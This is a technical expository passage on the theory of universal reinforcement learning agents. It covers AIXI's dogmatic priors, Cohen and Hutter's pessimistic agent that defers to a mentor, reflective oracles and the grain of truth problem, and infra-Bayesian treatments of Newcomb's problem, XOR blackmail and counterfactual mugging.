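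This can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogmatic prior keeps it on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI then averages a reward of 1/3 per bit, while tossing a coin would average 1/2. The prior has this effect only because AIXI takes future rewards into account. If it maximized only its next reward, it would succeed at this task.

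Leike and Hutter call another of their examples, the indifference prior, unnatural. It makes all actions look equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime, but it requires a programming language in which even the shortest program is longer than that lifetime. The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss as unnatural. With ε = 0.01, a program in the original language needs only about seven extra bits in the language that produces the dogmatic prior. Translating in the other direction also adds few bits if the protected policy is simple. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to hypothesis classes that do not contain the mixture. It gives each environment a twin that punishes deviation from the policy, and moves most of the weight to these twins.

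These results also undermine the standard claims that AIXI is optimal. Its intelligence score is the highest possible only if the measure uses the same prior as the agent. With a different prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and under some prior a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Another claim is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any two policies that differ, some computable environment rewards one forever and punishes the other from the first point where they choose differently.

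*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends adding an exploration component, such as Thompson sampling, so that the agent eventually deviates from the protected policy and discovers that the threat was empty. But some environments contain traps from which an agent can never recover, and it may be impossible to tell a real trap from an imaginary one without testing it. It is therefore hard to fix both AIXI's dogmatism and its vulnerability to traps. Bayes-optimal agents do, however, learn to act optimally in a class of environments where every mistake can be undone, provided they look further and further ahead.

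### Pessimism about the likeliest models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines a universal agent that is cautious about unfamiliar actions as a safety measure. Like AIXI, it starts with a Bayesian prior over complete models of the environment. At each step, it selects models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses its policy by maximin over this set.

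The following example shows the effect of β on a choice between a familiar plan and a new one.

| Model | Posterior probability | Value of familiar plan | Value of new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

A Bayesian prefers the new plan, which has an expected value of 0.81, to the familiar plan, which has 0.49. With β = 0.8, the pessimistic agent considers only models A and B and also chooses the new plan. With β = 0.95, it also considers model C and chooses the familiar plan. With β = 0.99, it considers all four models, and every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

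In that last case, the agent asks a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe, to choose the action. It may also ask when the mentor seems likely to do better. To judge this, it draws one model of the environment and one of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

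Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually reaches at least that of the mentor's policy, and that the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero. The agent can also learn to outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails at random, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

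Their safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. With high probability, the agent will never be the first to cause E, even if its designers cannot describe E. The result requires the models to be complex enough to detect whether E has occurred.

The proof uses a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, much like the punishing environment in the dogmatic prior. Before E happens, the twin predicts every observation as well as the true environment does, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the set of models the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. If the mentor would never cause E, E will probably never happen.

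The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's prior probability. If that prior is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires 1 − β to be at most one in a hundred million. The agent would then consider even very improbable models and might need the mentor's help for a long time. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which should raise the posterior probability of the true environment and of its twin. If the twin's probability rose to one in a thousand, 1 − β could be as high as one in a hundred thousand.

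The agent does not know which events are bad, so it is also reluctant to cause beneficial events that have never happened. The mentor has to introduce them first. The performance results hold only in the limit, because traps make regret bounds impossible in such general environments. The agent is also intractable except with very simple model classes.

All these guarantees assume that the true environment belongs to the agent's hypothesis class. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless if the class contains every semicomputable environment, but no bounded agent can use such a class. If the class omits the true environment, every model in the agent's set may overestimate the reward of the same plan, and the agent's worst-case estimate is then not a real lower bound. The agent's avoidance of new events may be more robust to this problem than its performance guarantee, since a false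 model can also have a variant that gives low reward after a new event, but Cohen and Hutter do not prove a guarantee for that case. Raising β does not solve the problem, because it only adds more models from the same class.

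## Predictors and other agents in the environment

AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include an environment that contains a second AIXI. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that this is typical, since a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. Two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other, so if they learn about each other, at least one faces an unrealizable setting.

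One response is to look for a class of strategies large enough to contain the strategies that learn to do well against its members. Another is to use hypotheses that leave the other agent's behavior partly unspecified.

### When the best reply belongs to the class

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at every step whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player assumes that the other will cooperate until some unknown step t, which may be infinite, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. A player who expects the other to defect at step 20 does best to start defecting at step 19, which is also a strategy of this kind. So each player's prior can have a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy.

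Leike and colleagues point out that this no longer holds if the class also includes tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A player who has defected may do best to start cooperating again if the opponent may be playing tit for tat, and the original strategies never do this.

Classes that contain their own best replies matter because of a theorem Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. If Bayesian players know the game, play it repeatedly, and each have a grain of truth about the others' strategies, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

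Matching pennies shows why large classes are difficult. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each could predict the other's next move, both would win every round, which is impossible. In equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probability. But a player who maximizes expected reward has no reason to randomize unless heads and tails look exactly equally good. Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this in 2001 to argue that rational players generally fail to learn to predict each other.

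### What a reflective oracle answers

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves call the oracle. Each question consists of a program, an input and a threshold p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if this probability is above p and no if the program outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise it may give either answer or pick one at random.

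The oracle can avoid a paradox by randomizing its answers. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, in which case the oracle may give any answer.

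The oracle's answers are also not fully determined when a program may never produce an output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5, but it can switch from yes to no anywhere in between. If it switches at 0.4, a program can find that point by repeatedly halving the interval, then use 0.4 as the probability of a 1. This turns a semimeasure into an ordinary probability distribution.

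An agent can use the same device to choose between two actions. If their values are 0.7 and 0.6, it constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.55 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. It is, so the agent takes the first action. An ordinary program that approximates the two values might never determine whether they are equal. The oracle always gives an answer, and it may randomize when the values are equal, which is how exact maximizers can end up playing matching pennies at random.

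### What the oracle makes possible

Leike and colleagues prove that the class of strategies a program can compute with a fixed reflective oracle contains all computable strategies and a Bayes-optimal strategy for every lower semicomputable prior over the corresponding class of environments. An agent with such a prior therefore has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other agents of the same kind.

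They also show that some reflective oracle is limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers, although the program cannot determine how close its current guess is. At stage k, the program proposes answers to the first k questions, as probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^(−k). It runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check for contradictions, and returns to an earlier stage if it cannot extend its answers consistently. At stage ten, there are already about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, so the procedure is not practical.

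A grain of truth does not ensure good play if the agents don't know the game. In an example from the same paper, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but each has a dogmatic prior that leads it to expect zero reward forever if it deviates, so neither changes.

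Thompson sampling solves this problem if each agent keeps each sampled environment for a while before sampling again. Leike and colleagues prove that under this scheme, even in an unknown game, the probability that each agent's strategy is within ε of its best reply tends to 1 for any ε above zero. The agents may still be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

The 2016 paper claimed, without proof, that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also applies to Bayesian agents with reflective oracles in known repeated games. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They construct a strategy in the class that dominates all the others, as Solomonoff's mixture dominates its hypotheses. Each player uses this strategy as a model of every opponent. They also show that players do not need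 to know that their opponents are Bayesian, and they extend limit-computable oracles to more than two possible outputs.

The oracle class avoids Foster and Young's argument, which requires adding a small random real number to every payoff. The class has only countably many programs, so it cannot cover arbitrary real payoffs, and the oracle can fill in missing probability so that heads and tails are exactly equally likely. John Nachbar's impossibility results also don't apply to the class. They assume that for every randomized strategy, the class has a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomized strategy gives substantial probability. The oracle class violates this assumption because it contains a strategy that, at each step t, acts differently from the t-th program on a list whenever that program is deterministic.

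### One shared member of the core

*I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* describes the same construction in terms of credal sets. In the example above, the semimeasure's core allows any probability of a 1 from 0.3 to 0.5, and the oracle picks one member of the core by choosing 0.4. It makes such a choice for every program at once, and the choices stay consistent when the programs reason about each other.

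There are many ways to make these choices, so the agents have to share an oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and must both keep left or both keep right. One consistent oracle may have them both keep left, and another may have them both keep right. Drivers who consult different oracles could each make a good prediction according to their own oracle and still collide.

Wyeth and colleagues call this shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify, although they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. They still regard the grain of truth problem as solved, whereas Kosoy and Pathak describe it as open. The two groups probably differ on what counts as a natural class. The 2025 construction meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but a bounded agent cannot compute its strategies, and two agents built separately would have no reason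 to agree on an oracle.

### Laws instead of complete environments

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described an agent's inability to fit into its own hypothesis space as a special case of unrealizability. Infra-Bayesianism therefore represents other agents with incomplete hypotheses, as it does anything else too complex to model.

For an agent that acts, such a hypothesis can be a crisp causal law, which is built from a set of environments. Each environment, together with a policy, gives a probability distribution over infinite histories of actions and observations. The law maps each policy to the credal set of these distributions. Suppose a household robot knows only that someone will answer a knock with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, which may depend on anything that has happened before. The law maps the policy "always knock" to the set of all distributions over histories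 that respect this range. The robot picks the policy with the highest lower expectation.

The theory uses deterministic policies, which always choose the same action after the same history. The agent can still randomize by choosing an action such as "use this random number generator" and receiving the result as an observation. Allowing randomized policies would mean assuming that the agent has a source of randomness that the environment cannot predict or influence. With deterministic policies, a hypothesis has to specify whether the environment can predict or influence the generator.

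### Newcomb's problem

A predictor can respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. The standard example is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent one. In Aryal and colleagues' version, the transparent box holds 1. The closed box holds 10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

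| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 11 | 1 |

The predictor has already acted, so taking both boxes always earns 1 more than taking one. But agents who take one box usually find it full.

Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box, and let α be the predictor's accuracy, from 1/2 for pure guessing to 1 for perfection. The predictor reads p and expects one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent gets 10 whenever that happens, and another 1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its expected reward is

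10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p) = p(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α.

The expected payoff rises with p, the probability of taking one box, if the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55, and falls with p if α is below 0.55. Always taking one box earns 10α on average, and always taking both earns 11 − 10α. When α is 0.9, these averages are 9 and 2.

A reinforcement learner that compares the average rewards of its actions gets this wrong. For any fixed p, taking both boxes gives 1 more reward on average, so the learner shifts towards doing so. The predictor detects this shift and usually leaves the closed box empty. Aryal and colleagues cite a general result by Bell and others that learners of this type can settle only on policies that look best given the predictions those policies cause.

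Aryal and colleagues' own agent calculates the value of each policy on a grid and chooses the best. It consistently took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy tested. However, the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Its beliefs were also precise, because each policy had a single known expected reward. The run confirms that the program evaluates policies correctly, but does not test whether an agent could discover that something is predicting it.

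### The Nirvana trick

Aryal and colleagues let the reward depend directly on the policy. A crisp causal law cannot represent this dependence, because every environment in its set responds only to actions. The set could contain one environment where a perfect predictor expected the agent to take one box and another where it expected the agent to take both. But the worst-case reward would then be 0 for taking one box and 1 for taking both, so a maximin agent takes both.

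In the Nirvana trick, each environment is built around a prediction of the agent's policy, and the agent receives infinite reward if it ever acts differently. Maximin scores a policy by its worst case, so environments whose predictions the policy would contradict don't affect its score.

| | Environment assumes one box | Environment assumes both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | Infinite | 10 |
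| Agent takes both boxes | Infinite | 1 | 1 |

The agent now takes one box. It does not expect an infinite reward, which serves only to remove impossible combinations from the calculation.

The trick fails if the agent never gets a chance to contradict a false assumption. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts 10 in the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. With a perfect predictor, the best plan is to take only the second box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, which earns 10. But the set also contains an environment based on the false assumption that the agent would take both boxes if the second were full. In that environment the second box is empty, so the agent takes both and gets 1. Because the agent never sees a full box, its actions never contradict the assumption. The plan's worst case is therefore 1, no better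 than always taking both.

To rule this out, the theory requires pseudocausality, meaning that the environment must not depend on what the agent would do in a situation with probability zero. A small chance of error satisfies this condition. If the predictor fills or empties the box by mistake 1% of the time, the agent sees a full box with positive probability in every environment. Any false assumption then gives an infinite expected reward and is eliminated. The best plan is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91, compared with 1.1 for always taking both boxes.

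### Missing probability instead of infinite reward

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory essays, later replaces crisp credal sets with a "fuzzy" version. The essay *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses this version to model agents that face the same problem repeatedly. The basic object in the fuzzy version is a contribution, which gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. As with a semimeasure, these numbers may add up to less than 1.

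If the agent minimizes losses, missing probability can replace an infinite reward. Losses are never negative, so the best possible loss is zero, and missing probability adds zero to the expected loss. A hypothesis can therefore remove probability whenever the agent contradicts the prediction.

Repetition makes up for the fact that zero loss is only finitely good. In the transparent-box problem with a 1% error rate and a loss of 11 minus the payoff, the best plan has an expected loss of 1.09 per round if the predictor is right about the agent's plan. If the predictor wrongly assumes that the agent would take both boxes when the second is full, the expected loss is 9.9, because the second box is empty 99% of the time and taking both boxes then has a loss of 10. But in the other 1%, the agent contradicts the assumption and the remaining probability disappears, along with all later losses. With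 many rounds left, avoiding the later losses outweighs the extra loss in the current round. In the worst case, wrong assumptions therefore occur only in about the last 220 rounds, and their effect on the average loss becomes negligible as the series gets longer.

With a perfect predictor, repeating the problem does not help, because the box can stay empty forever without the agent's actions contradicting anything. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a sufficient condition for the method to approximate the optimal decision, but does not show that it does so in every problem. Kosoy's statement on AXRP that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this type is therefore too strong unless it excludes problems that violate pseudocausality.

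### Is this evidential decision theory?

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the expected reward given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes, which implies taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Critics have objected that infra-Bayesianism merely restates evidential decision theory, using the Nirvana trick instead of assigning zero probability to false predictions.

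The objection is right for Newcomb's original problem. The agent's expected reward is 10α given that it takes one box and 11 − 10α given that it takes both, so an evidential agent with the same information would have made the same choices as the agent in the experiment. The experiment therefore cannot support Aryal and colleagues' claim that their agent, unlike an evidential agent, chooses correctly for the right reason.

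The theories disagree on a problem called XOR blackmail. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost its owner 1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether the house has termites and can predict the owner sends a letter demanding 1,000 only if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or the owner will pay on receiving the letter. Once the letter arrives, payment is evidence that there are no termites, so an evidential agent pays. But an owner who always refuses has an expected loss of 10,000 from termites. An owner who always pays has the same expected loss from termites and also pays 1,000 in the 99% of cases without them, for an expected loss of 10,990. An infra-Bayesian agent evaluates the whole plan and refuses. Its update rule keeps the value of what would have happened without the letter, so it still refuses after the letter arrives.

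Evidential and infra-Bayesian agents differ in the same way in counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100, and on heads, it pays 10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails. An evidential agent that has seen tails refuses, because paying now only costs it 100. Before the toss, a plan to pay has an expected value of 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = 4,950, and the infra-Bayesian agent follows this plan even after seeing tails.

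The objection therefore fails as a general claim, but these two examples do not require credal sets. As in Omega's betting game, a Bayesian that chooses its whole plan in advance and models the predictor's response makes the same choices. Philosophers call this approach updateless decision theory.

Credal sets make a difference if the agent does not know how accurate the predictor is. Suppose the accuracy in Newcomb's original problem may be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. Always taking one box guarantees an expected reward of at least 5, and always taking both guarantees at least 2. If the agent takes one box with probability 1/2, its expected reward is 5.5 at every accuracy, so this is the maximin choice. A Bayesian who considers all these accuracies equally likely would always take one box, for an expected reward of 7, although this would fall to 5 if the accuracy were 0.5.

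But if the predictor's accuracy can depend on how the agent's coin lands, the coin toss guarantees only 3.5, and a maximin agent always takes one box.
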